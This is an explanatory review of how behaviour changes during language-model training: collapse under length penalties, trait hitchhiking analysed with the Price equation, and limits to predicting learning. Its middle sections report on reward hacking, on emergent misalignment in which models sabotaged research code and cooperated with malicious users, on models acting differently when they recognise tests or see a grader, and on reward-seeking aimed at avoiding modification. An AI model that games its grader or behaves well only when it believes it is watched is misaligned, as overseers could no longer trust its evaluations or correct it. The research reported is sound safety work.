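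Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which is expensive, so developers add a reward for brevity. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested how this reward affects GRPO. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 answers. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. A wrong answer received a penalty that depended on its length, weighted by β. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens. Before training, the model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

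| Step | β = 0, first seed | β = 0, second seed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

All three runs that penalised wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the two that didn't penalise them. None of the four had recovered by step 1,200. At step 400, all five runs had still looked successful, with much shorter answers and almost the same accuracy.

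Lee and colleagues attribute the effect of β to division by the standard deviation. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards differ only through the length penalty, and the division cancels β, so a tiny penalty can have as much effect as a large one. Two wrong answers then receive advantages of +1 and −1 whether β is 0.01 or 0.10, and whether their lengths differ by 10 tokens or 1,000. With β = 0, both would receive zero.

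Lee and colleagues' explanation has gaps. An advantage calculated in this way cannot exceed √15, or about 3.9, in a group of 16, yet they say that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths become equal. Groups with only wrong answers are also uncommon, making up about 2.8% of groups on questions the model gets right 20% of the time and almost none at 70%. In mixed groups at 70%, a penalty with β = 0.01 changes an advantage by at most about 0.02. The printed reward formula also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, while the proof assumes the opposite.

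The comparison is too small to distinguish the penalty's effect from chance. All three runs with the penalty collapsed, as did one of the two without it. The run with β = 0 that collapsed followed almost the same course as the run with β = 0.01, and the run with the largest penalty collapsed last. The bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, may therefore have been enough to cause the collapses. GRPO with a reward for accuracy alone stayed stable and still reduced the length to 4,091 tokens by step 1,000. Lee and colleagues also report a wider comparison in which all 8 methods with a continuous penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with 1 of the 6 others, but these totals add up to 14, and they list only 11 configurations.

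Their remedy, ACOER, leaves wrong answers unpenalised and gives short correct ones a bonus that starts small, grows by 2% while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% when accuracy drops. The model trained with ACOER ended at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, but its accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Lee and colleagues tested ACOER only on Qwen3-1.7B. One of the two runs with β = 0 also stayed stable, so a single stable ACOER run is weak evidence that the method prevents instability.

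### Whether collapsed runs recover

Few studies continue a collapsed run long enough to find out whether it would recover unaided. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), which fine-tuned a robot policy, provides some examples. It counted a task as collapsed when its success rate fell below half its starting level. Some collapsed tasks later recovered during the same run, so these collapses were transients in the strict sense. The overall success rate recovered less reliably. Two of three seeds ended far below their starting level with fixed exploration noise, while all three stayed close to it when the noise depended on the policy's uncertainty.

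Most other recoveries required intervention. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) first trained models to increase their own confidence, which narrowed their answers, and then switched to GRPO with checked answers for 40 steps. One model's entropy had fallen to 0.13, and it wrote only about four tokens of reasoning. After the switch, its answers grew longer and its accuracy rose gradually to 14.2%, close to the 14.6% it reached from an earlier, less narrow checkpoint. Another, whose entropy had fallen to 0.08, briefly reached 13.9% and then declined to 12.9%. The difference is small and the runs were short, but the results are consistent with a point beyond which the policy produces too little variety to learn from.

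*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested more directly whether the starting point matters, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Training rewarded agreement among the model's own answers and added a bonus for exploration. When the model collapsed, it gave the same letter for most answers. In some settings, a bonus that prevented collapse in a model whose answers were still varied was too small to reverse the collapse once it had happened, but a larger bonus did reverse it. Restoring settings that used to work may therefore not restore the earlier behaviour, because the collapsed model keeps producing data that sustain the collapse.

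Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids this problem because it restores the policy as well as the settings. *Long-MDR* (2026), a report on training research agents, describes doing this when entropy has fallen steadily and the reward has stopped rising. The developers resumed training from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate, and the new run improved past the point where the original had stalled. They did not use the larger bonus from the start because the exploration that helps after a collapse can disrupt learning if it is added earlier.

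## Behaviour that changes during training without being rewarded

Most of the collapses in the previous section eventually lowered the score that training was meant to raise, but other changes in behaviour don't affect the score. For example, a reward for correct arithmetic depends only on the final number, not on the model's tone, its wording or how readily it accepts a user's suggestion. Researchers call measurable tendencies like these *traits*.

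Training can change a trait that the reward ignores, because an update makes whole outputs more or less likely, including the parts nobody scored. Animal breeders have long seen the same effect. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the foxes to introduce *trait hitchhiking*, in which training amplifies or suppresses a trait that the reward does not target.

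### A swing behind a rising reward

A trait can rise and then fall while the reward climbs steadily. Suppose a model answers questions with four options, each with a hint from the user that is right half the time. At first the model guesses on 90% of questions, copies the hint on 9% and calculates the answer on 1%. Guessing earns an average reward of 0.25, copying earns 0.5 and calculating earns 1. Each update multiplies the share of each habit by its reward divided by the current average reward.

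| Updates | Guesses | Copies the hint | Calculates | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 63% | 25% | 11% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 28% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 18% | 29% | 52% | 0.72 |
| 6 | 2% | 12% | 86% | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 3% | 96% | 0.98 |

Copying more than triples and then almost disappears, although the reward rises at every update. Copying spreads as long as it earns more reward than the average answer. Once the average reward passes 0.5, copying earns less than average and starts to decline. A developer who watched only the reward would not notice this rise and fall.

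### The Price equation

The biologist George Price published a general equation for such changes in 1970, to describe how natural selection alters the average value of a trait in a population. Soubki and colleagues derive the same equation for a model in training. Their population is all pairs of a prompt and an answer, each weighted by how likely the model is to produce it.

Let s be the trait score of a pair before an update and s + Δs its score afterwards. Let ω be the pair's new probability divided by its old one, and let E[·] mean an average taken with the old probabilities. The average trait is E[s] before the update and E[ω·(s + Δs)] after it, so

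change in the trait = E[ω·s] − E[s] + E[ω·Δs].

The new probabilities must add up to 1, which means that E[ω] = 1. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The covariance of ω and s is therefore E[ω·s] − 1·E[s], which matches the first two terms, and the equation becomes

change in the trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

The covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive when the update favours outputs with the trait. The other term, *transmission*, covers changes in the scores of the outputs themselves.

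For example, a model might have four equally likely outputs with trait scores s of 1, 1, 0 and 0, for an average of 50%. An update multiplies their probabilities by ω, which is 1.4, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 respectively. The average of ω·s is (1.4 + 1.0)/4 = 0.6, and subtracting the original average of 0.5 gives a covariance of 0.1. If the scores stay fixed, the trait therefore rises to 60%, which is the sum of the first two outputs' new probabilities, 35% and 25%.

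The scores stay fixed when the trait depends only on the text, such as whether an answer copies a wrong hint. But a trait measured inside the network, such as the activity of a group of neurons, can change for the same text because the update alters the network. If the first output's score in the example fell from 1 to 0.8, the transmission term would be 0.35 × (−0.2) = −0.07, and the trait would reach only 53%.

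The equation follows from the definitions, provided that every output possible after the update was also possible before it. Experiments therefore cannot refute it, and can only test how well a limited sample of outputs estimates its terms. The equation also takes ω as given, so it can be used to attribute a rise in a trait to the reweighting of outputs, but not to explain why training reweighted them that way.

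### Copying wrong hints

To check the accounting in a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each question came with four options and a hint such as "My guess is B." The reward was 1 for choosing the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint. In five conditions, the hints were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and a sixth condition had no hints. They ran each condition with three seeds, for 18 runs in total. Each run lasted 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question.

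*Sycophancy* here means the tendency to follow a user's wrong hint. The model answered each of 512 separate questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The score is how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that same option when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0 even if it often answers wrongly, and a model that always copies them scores 1.

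Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. Changing the hint had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. This pattern fits the example above, because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying beats guessing only when the hints are more accurate than that. Averaged over seeds, the change calculated from the covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 in every condition.

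The same researchers also tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base while it learned to solve word problems. They chose these from the thousands identified by a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. At the start, five were more active in correct answers, five were more active in wrong answers, and five had no clear link to correctness. Over 20 updates, the features linked to correct answers generally became more active, and those linked to wrong answers became less active. Both changes levelled off after about three to five updates, while accuracy on the training questions kept improving. The unlinked features mostly stayed near their starting levels, although some changed temporarily.

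For these features, the estimated and measured changes from one checkpoint to the next correlated at 0.98. But Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one they measured, which kept the transmission term at zero. They concede that freezing the lower layers may be impractical, and ordinary training changes all the layers. Their estimates were therefore shown to be accurate only for the other term, which is the easier one. Calculating ω also requires the updated model, so the method can explain a change only after it has happened.

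### What drives the selection

One covariance combines every influence on the update, so if a model becomes more sycophantic, a developer cannot tell from that number alone whether the cause is the hints, a penalty on length or the mixture of tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses this problem with a framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, developed the framework with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and they checked it on several RL pipelines and models. They want to use measurements to compare and test the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject, so that a developer can address the cause of an unwanted trait directly.

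Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, one of the qualitative arguments, predicts that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. How common the pattern was beforehand also matters. In the table above, calculating takes over even though it starts at 1%, because it earns the most. If it had started at zero, it could not have spread, and copying would have taken over instead.

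Low starting probabilities also help explain why a new behaviour can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a behaviour accounts for one output in a million, and each update doubles its odds. Its share of outputs stays below 1% for 13 updates and passes 50% at the 20th. The odds grow at the same rate throughout, but a developer who tests a few hundred outputs at a time would probably not see the behaviour for most of that period.

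A trait may also drift because training does not constrain it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied the strange, seemingly nonsensical wording that appears in some models' written reasoning. He proved that RL with checkable answers permits this drift to continue without limit, whereas supervised training on example texts does not. This fits the fact that supervised training scores every token, while the RL reward may depend only on the answer. In his experiments, the drift arose when the model was learning reasoning tasks that the base model could not be prompted to do. The logits in the previous sections' pretraining runs drifted for a similar reason, because shifting them all by the same amount did not change the loss.

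Koller also proved that a developer cannot limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. He concludes that keeping a frontier model's reasoning readable may reduce its performance. The proof establishes a trade-off, but a small restriction on wording might reduce the reward very little in practice.

### Sudden changes in fine-tuning

Traits can also change far outside the subject of the training. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned well-behaved models to write insecure code. The models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, one advised a bored user to try taking random expired medicines. Betley and colleagues named this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. Harmless training data can also have this effect. In follow-up work, a model that had learned to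 give birds their 19th-century names also expressed 19th-century opinions about women.

These models learned by supervised training, without a reward, but the principle is similar. The loss measured how well the model predicted the code or the names, and did not score its medical advice or its opinions. The Price equation also applies to this kind of training. It would show that harmful answers became more likely, but not why examples of insecure code should affect answers about medicine. Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as one mechanism for emergent misalignment, though they did not test this in their experiments.

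In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues studied when the change happens. They produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They also produced it with the simplest possible *adapter*, a small set of added weights that, in this form, pushes the network's activity along a single direction. Partway through training, that direction turned abruptly. Misaligned behaviour changed sharply at about the same point, most visibly when they amplified the adapter's effect.

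In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch dated the change from the model's outputs instead. They measured how far the whole distribution of answers had shifted and how much of the shift came from particular traits, such as alignment or verbosity. Another language model scored the answers for these traits, using descriptions in plain English. The behaviour changed after the gradient's size had peaked, so a developer who used the peak to date the change would place it too early.

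Turner and colleagues took their misaligned models from the end of training, so the abrupt change was a move to a new settled behaviour, not a transient in the strict sense.

### Misbehaviour that spreads from reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a test program report success. The reward directly reinforces the hack. Anthropic found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that other misbehaviour can follow, even though the reward does not directly reinforce it.

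Researchers gave a pretrained model information about hacks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it by RL on real coding tasks that were vulnerable to those hacks. When the model learned to hack, its scores on several unrelated tests of misalignment rose sharply at the same time. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage the research project's own code, although none of these behaviours had been rewarded.

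*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tracked hacking and misalignment during RL in an open model, Olmo-7b. The most severe examples came from runs in which a prompt introduced the hacks, but some of the runs that used synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. Ranking training methods by their worst examples can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how often the model misbehaves.

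Anthropic's own later work found that cheating spread much less to other behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues (August 2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible to solve honestly. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated and hacked readily in benchmark-style tasks, but it was no worse than the regular model in tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet.

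Hacker Opus did, however, misbehave in these ways when the prompt included a statement that its work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible in its surroundings. It misbehaved only in this type of situation, but researchers could recreate the situation around almost any request. A safety test without signs of grading would have missed the misbehaviour.

Other training may account for part of the difference between the two studies. In the 2025 experiments, ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but misalignment persisted in tasks where it acted on its own. Its behaviour therefore also depended on the situation, though on a different feature of it.

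How the training context frames a hack also seems to matter. In 2025 Anthropic reduced the spread by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, even though the model went on hacking. Betley and colleagues had already found that training on insecure code did not produce general misalignment when the user said the code was for a cybersecurity class. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a similar explanation could apply to Hacker Opus, whose hacks served to pass a test. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with both earlier results.

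### Evaluation awareness and reward-seeking

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one experimental training run at OpenAI, the measured rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. Evaluation awareness also seems to increase between generations of models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that more capable models find it easier to notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response.

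The path can reverse on the way. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, used the checkpoints that the developers of Olmo 3 published from every stage of training. They counted how often the model stated in its reasoning that it was being tested:

- In pretraining, the rate was about 1%.
- Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised it substantially.
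- Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought it back down.
- RL with checkable answers raised it again.

The 32-billion-parameter model's rate roughly doubled after about three more weeks of RL, with no other changes. The fall in the middle came with a different training method, so it was not an unaided recovery. A developer who measured the trait only after that stage would have concluded that the problem was gone.

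Earlier work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, cited by Bharadwaj and Kirk, found that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they otherwise would. It can also make them look less safe. In a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, described by Infobae, six OpenAI models had to respect warnings while they worked. All six did so less often in the test than in comparable real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified what the test was about, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, but the gap suggests that what a model thinks a test is for can matter more than its awareness of being tested.

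OpenAI defines a related trait, *reward-seeking*, as a model representing its grader and adapting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake or pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. In ordinary training the grader usually prefers the intended behaviour, so good performance does not show whether the model is following the intended behaviour or the grader's preference.

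*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or those of another authority, such as the user or the law. The researchers took checkpoints from different points in an RL run and fine-tuned each on synthetic documents describing what the grader and the other authority liked. They then compared whose preferences each checkpoint followed, and reported that reward-seeking increased with the amount of RL.

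The increase does not seem to be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find the effect. Its code, training documents and test outputs are public. The result counts against the idea that any RL with checkable answers produces reward-seeking, but it does not refute the original finding, because Olmo 3's RL differed in its tasks and scale. RL did raise evaluation awareness in the same family of models, so a developer cannot infer one of these traits from the other.

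*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to offer a possible reason for the difference. Only coding tasks reinforce a habit that helps only with coding, whereas every task could reinforce working out what the grader wants. In the model, more diverse RL therefore favours reward-seeking, which becomes dominant with enough diversity even if it starts out very unlikely. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Nobody has shown that diversity explains the results on Olmo 3, but developers could test this by varying the number of task types in otherwise identical runs.

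### Which changes fade

The clearest case of a behaviour that appears and then vanishes during training is in-context learning in small networks trained on artificial data. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a rule from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Aaditya Singh and colleagues trained networks on sequences of images and labels that ended with an image to be labelled. A network could find the label by looking for a matching image earlier in the sequence, or by memorising, over many sequences, which label belonged to which kind of image.

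Testing the networks on sequences with newly assigned labels distinguished in-context learning from memorisation, because memorised labels were useless there. In-context learning emerged and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling. This pattern appeared across a range of network sizes and datasets. A penalty on large weights seemed to make in-context learning last longer.

A follow-up by Singh and colleagues, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), examined what replaced in-context learning. The network's final strategy was a hybrid that relied on memorised labels but still depended on the right label being present in the sequence. This strategy competed with in-context learning and eventually displaced it, so the network did not return to its original state when the ability disappeared. The two strategies also shared parts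 of the network, and in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the slower strategy was developing alongside it. Singh and colleagues used a mathematical model of this interaction to find a training set-up in which in-context learning persisted, so the ability is temporary only under some conditions.

Copying fades in the worked example simply because calculating earns more reward. The models that Soubki and colleagues trained with 50% accurate hints could also have earned more by calculating, yet after 100 updates they still followed almost every wrong hint. GRPO-style training may have preserved this habit, because a question provides no learning signal when all eight answers copy the hint and earn the same reward. If the model departs from the hint in 1% of its answers, only about 8% of groups contain a departure, and it helps only if the new answer is correct. A longer run might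 eventually have displaced the habit, but training has very few alternatives to select once nearly every output shares a trait.

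## How far learning can be predicted

A developer can apply the Price equation only after the model has been updated, so it can account for a change in behaviour but cannot forecast one. A forecast has to use measurements taken before the change. Forecasting should be easiest when the developer knows the learning rule exactly and training involves no randomness. Even then, some learners become unpredictable after a limited time.

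### Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two players who play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly and learn from the results. Each player chooses rock, paper or scissors with certain probabilities, and learning changes those probabilities:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ · (payoff of move i − average payoff)

Here xᵢ is the probability of move i, so moves that score above the player's average become more likely. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In a tie, the first player scores a small amount ε and the second scores −ε, so the two scores always sum to zero.

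With ε = 0, the probabilities go round in regular patterns for ever. With larger ε, some starting points lead to *chaos*, in which paths from almost identical starts move apart exponentially. A small initial gap δ grows on average to δ·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. The motion is chaotic if the largest exponent is positive.

Sato and colleagues calculated the exponents for five starts, in which the first player had a 50% chance of playing rock and between a 1% and 5% chance of playing paper. With ε = 0.25, the largest exponent was 0.049 at 1% paper, 0.035 at 2% and 0.017 at 3%, but practically zero at 4% and 5%. With ε = 0.5, the 4% start was chaotic too. Regular and chaotic paths lie so close together that any measurement error may make it impossible to tell which kind a player is on.

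### The prediction horizon

Suppose an observer measures the starting probabilities with an error δ and can tolerate a forecast error of Δ. The forecast fails when δ·e^(λt) reaches Δ, which happens at

t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

With λ = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁶ and Δ = 0.1, the horizon is about 230 units of time. A measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about 138 units, and doubling the horizon requires a measurement 100,000 times more accurate.

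If one round of play takes one unit of time, these times are also numbers of rounds. But Sato and colleagues' equations describe the limit in which each round changes the probabilities very little. If a round advances the equations by a hundredth of a unit, the same horizon of 230 units is 23,000 rounds. Slower learning therefore makes play predictable for more rounds, but the players learn proportionately less in each round.

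Some properties of a chaotic learner remain predictable beyond the horizon. In this game, every path gives the players the same long-run average payoff as the *Nash equilibrium*, the point where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. At the equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time, and the first player earns ε/3 per round on average. An observer can therefore forecast the long-run average exactly, but not the payoff at a given step, which deviates from that average more on a chaotic path than at the equilibrium.

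The overall shape of the motion can also be predictable. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) estimated the equations of the ε = 0.25 game from limited data and compared where the true and estimated paths crossed a chosen surface. The two patterns of crossings were almost indistinguishable. A forecast of a single path from the estimated equations would still fail at the horizon, because any small error in the equations grows like an error in the starting point.

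If the two players' tie payoffs add up to more than zero, the players keep switching between moves, staying near each one for irregular periods that grow longer on average. Sato and colleagues call this an infinitely persistent chaotic transient.

### When many learners adapt to one another

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) look for a way to predict whether a game will settle. They compare this with fluid dynamics, where engineers use a single number to estimate whether a flow is likely to be turbulent, without calculating the path of each drop.

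Each player keeps a score for every possible action. At each step, a score loses a fraction α of its old value and gains the payoff the action would have earned against the other players' current probabilities of choosing each action. The parameter β sets how strongly players favour high-scoring actions. The payoffs are random but stay fixed throughout the game.

When α/β is large, players forget quickly and settle at a single resting point. When it is small, the result depends on whether their interests agree. If payoffs are positively correlated, the players settle at one of several resting points. If they are negatively correlated, play is usually chaotic. For uncorrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that a single stable resting point requires

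α/β > √(e·(p − 1)),

where p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so adding players makes it less likely that the game will settle.

This formula gives a forecast before anyone plays, and simulations of negatively correlated games support the theory behind it. The agreement was good for two players with 50 actions each and poorer for five players with four actions each, as expected, because the calculation assumes many actions. Close to a boundary, a small change in α can change the behaviour. In one set of three-player examples, α = 0.038 produced a repeating cycle and α = 0.037 produced chaos.

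Some games looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled. Sanders and colleagues stopped each simulation after 500,000 steps and classed the game as chaotic if play had neither settled nor begun to repeat. They also calculated Lyapunov exponents, which convinced them that most of these games really were chaotic. But a particular game classed as chaotic might still have settled later, because an observer who sees only the play cannot tell a very long transient from permanent chaos.

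Whether a population's behaviour settles can also depend on how fast it learns. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* gives an example with two equally large groups, one of which learns three times as fast as the other. The population settles at low overall learning rates, but becomes unstable or chaotic as the rates rise together. There is no simple general test for chaos, and *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) notes that it is difficult to determine whether chaos occurs over a large region of starting points.

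These results all concern learners that adapt to one another, so they do not show that training a single neural network is chaotic in the same sense. Such training can still be sensitive to tiny differences, and in one case the final return from a single seed depended on the type of graphics card. But without a measured Lyapunov exponent, nobody can calculate how far ahead such a run can be predicted.

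### Slow recovery as a warning

A developer who cannot forecast a system's path may still be able to notice that it is about to become unstable. Before many such transitions, the force that returns the system to its resting point weakens gradually, so the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is *critical slowing down*, and a one-line model shows how it works:

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + noise

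Here x is the distance from the resting point and φ is the share of that distance that remains after one step. At φ = 1, nothing pulls the system back. If the noise has variance 1, the variance V of x satisfies V = φ²·V + 1, so V = 1/(1 − φ²).

| φ | Steps to lose half of a deviation | Variance of x | Independent measurements equivalent to 1,000 successive ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 600 |
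| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 | 105 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 | 10 |

The rise in variance is a warning of the transition, but it is hard to use because estimates of the variance are least reliable where the rise is largest. As the last column shows, successive values of x near the transition are so alike that a thousand of them estimate the variance about as well as ten independent values would.

The same formula applies when φ is close to −1, because it depends only on φ². In the earlier gradient-descent example with a threshold curvature of 200, the multiplier is −0.9 at a curvature of 190 and −0.99 at 199. In principle, the noise from random batches should therefore produce larger swings as a network approaches the threshold.

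Some transitions give no such warning. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) discusses systems that noise alone pushes from one stable state to another. An unusual series of random pushes carries the system too far without the restoring force ever weakening, so there is no gradual change to detect. A sudden change from outside, such as the hidden spring that Ashby imagined for his homeostat, gives no warning either.

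The bursting controller described earlier is a worse case, because its recovery speeds up before the controller fails. A monitor looking for slower recovery would have indicated that the controller was becoming safer.

### Why past collapses mislead

Researchers often test a warning signal by looking for it in records of systems that are known to have collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) compare this mistake to one made in a criminal case. The prosecution calculated that a random innocent person was very unlikely to match a detailed description. The lower courts treated that small probability as the probability that a man who matched the description was innocent, and convicted him. The California Supreme Court reversed the decision.

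The probability that a signal appeared before a known collapse differs from the probability that a collapse will follow the signal. Suppose that 1% of training runs collapse, and that the signal appears before 90% of collapses but also in 20% of healthy runs. Out of 10,000 runs, 90 would show the signal and collapse, while 1,980 would show it and stay healthy, so only about 4% of the runs with the signal would collapse.

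Selecting collapsed systems can also create a false signal. If noise caused the collapse, the record ends with an unusually large excursion, and the variance rises during it. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* adds that the same bias affects any large deviation, even one from which the system returns. The most extreme records from a collection of stable systems would also show rising variance.

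A fair test therefore has to include systems that survived. For each possible alarm level, the test counts how many collapses the alarm catches and how often it gives a false alarm. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) made such comparisons and found that reliable detection from summary statistics can be difficult even when the system follows the assumed model. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) similarly examined whether the signals can be detected in honeybee colonies with realistic sampling and noise, and whether they distinguish colonies that later collapse from those that survive. It concluded that the signals do not provide early warnings that can be acted on.

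Developers who search the logs of failed training runs for warnings risk the same mistake. The K2 Team's gradient signal, for instance, may have been part of the spike it seemed to predict. Researchers have also found internal signals that precede collapse in runs they deliberately disturbed. How useful those signals are also depends on how often they appear in runs that don't collapse.

### Forecasts from smaller models

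A forecast is much stronger evidence if researchers make it before the run, because once they know the results, they can choose the measurement, moment and threshold that fit best. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains an early example of such an advance forecast for large networks.

"Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities" showed that small language models trained at high learning rates fail in some of the same ways as much larger models trained at ordinary rates. In one of these failures, the attention logits grow until each token draws on only one other. Kimi K2's developers later used QK-Clip to limit this growth. Normalising the query and key vectors, whose dot product gives the logit, had already worked as a remedy in large models, and it also worked in small ones.

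Wortsman and colleagues tested whether they could predict this failure. They trained models of several sizes without the remedy, recorded the largest attention logit at step 2,000 of 100,000, and fitted a curve to the values at each learning rate. Every run in which the logit exceeded 10,000 had diverged, and the curve for a learning rate of 0.01 put the next larger model above that level. When they trained this model, which had 4.8 billion parameters, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value.

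Wortsman and colleagues predicted the larger model's divergence in advance, but they identified the threshold of 10,000 only after seeing the smaller runs. They also chose step 2,000 afterwards, because much earlier values were uninformative and much later the unstable runs had already diverged. They therefore tested the threshold separately by forcing the logits of a model with 10 million parameters to chosen sizes. The loss began to worsen when the logits reached around 1,000. At 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention layers, which suggests that large logits cause harm themselves rather than merely accompanying the failure.

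The researchers also used trends across model sizes to look for problems nobody had reported. The gradients shrank as models grew, approaching the size of a constant, 10⁻⁸, that the optimiser adds to a divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are that small, the constant shrinks the updates and the network learns too slowly. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model, lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, as the trend had suggested.

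Both forecasts were about a gradual process in a particular model. Wortsman and colleagues studied only slow divergence, not the fast loss spikes that forced the K2 Team to restart so often, and they confirmed the divergence in only one larger model. Thresholds can change with model size, as the collapse thresholds in *Linger and Lose* did, so a curve fitted to small models may be inaccurate for a model many times larger.

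### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Developers would also like to know how well a long RL run will end before they pay for it. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit an S-shaped curve to the score R after an amount of computation C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

In the curve relating score to computation, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how quickly the score rises. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods and combined existing ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the final score closely matched the curve they had extrapolated from the early stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the curve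 kept its shape for each subject when Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together.

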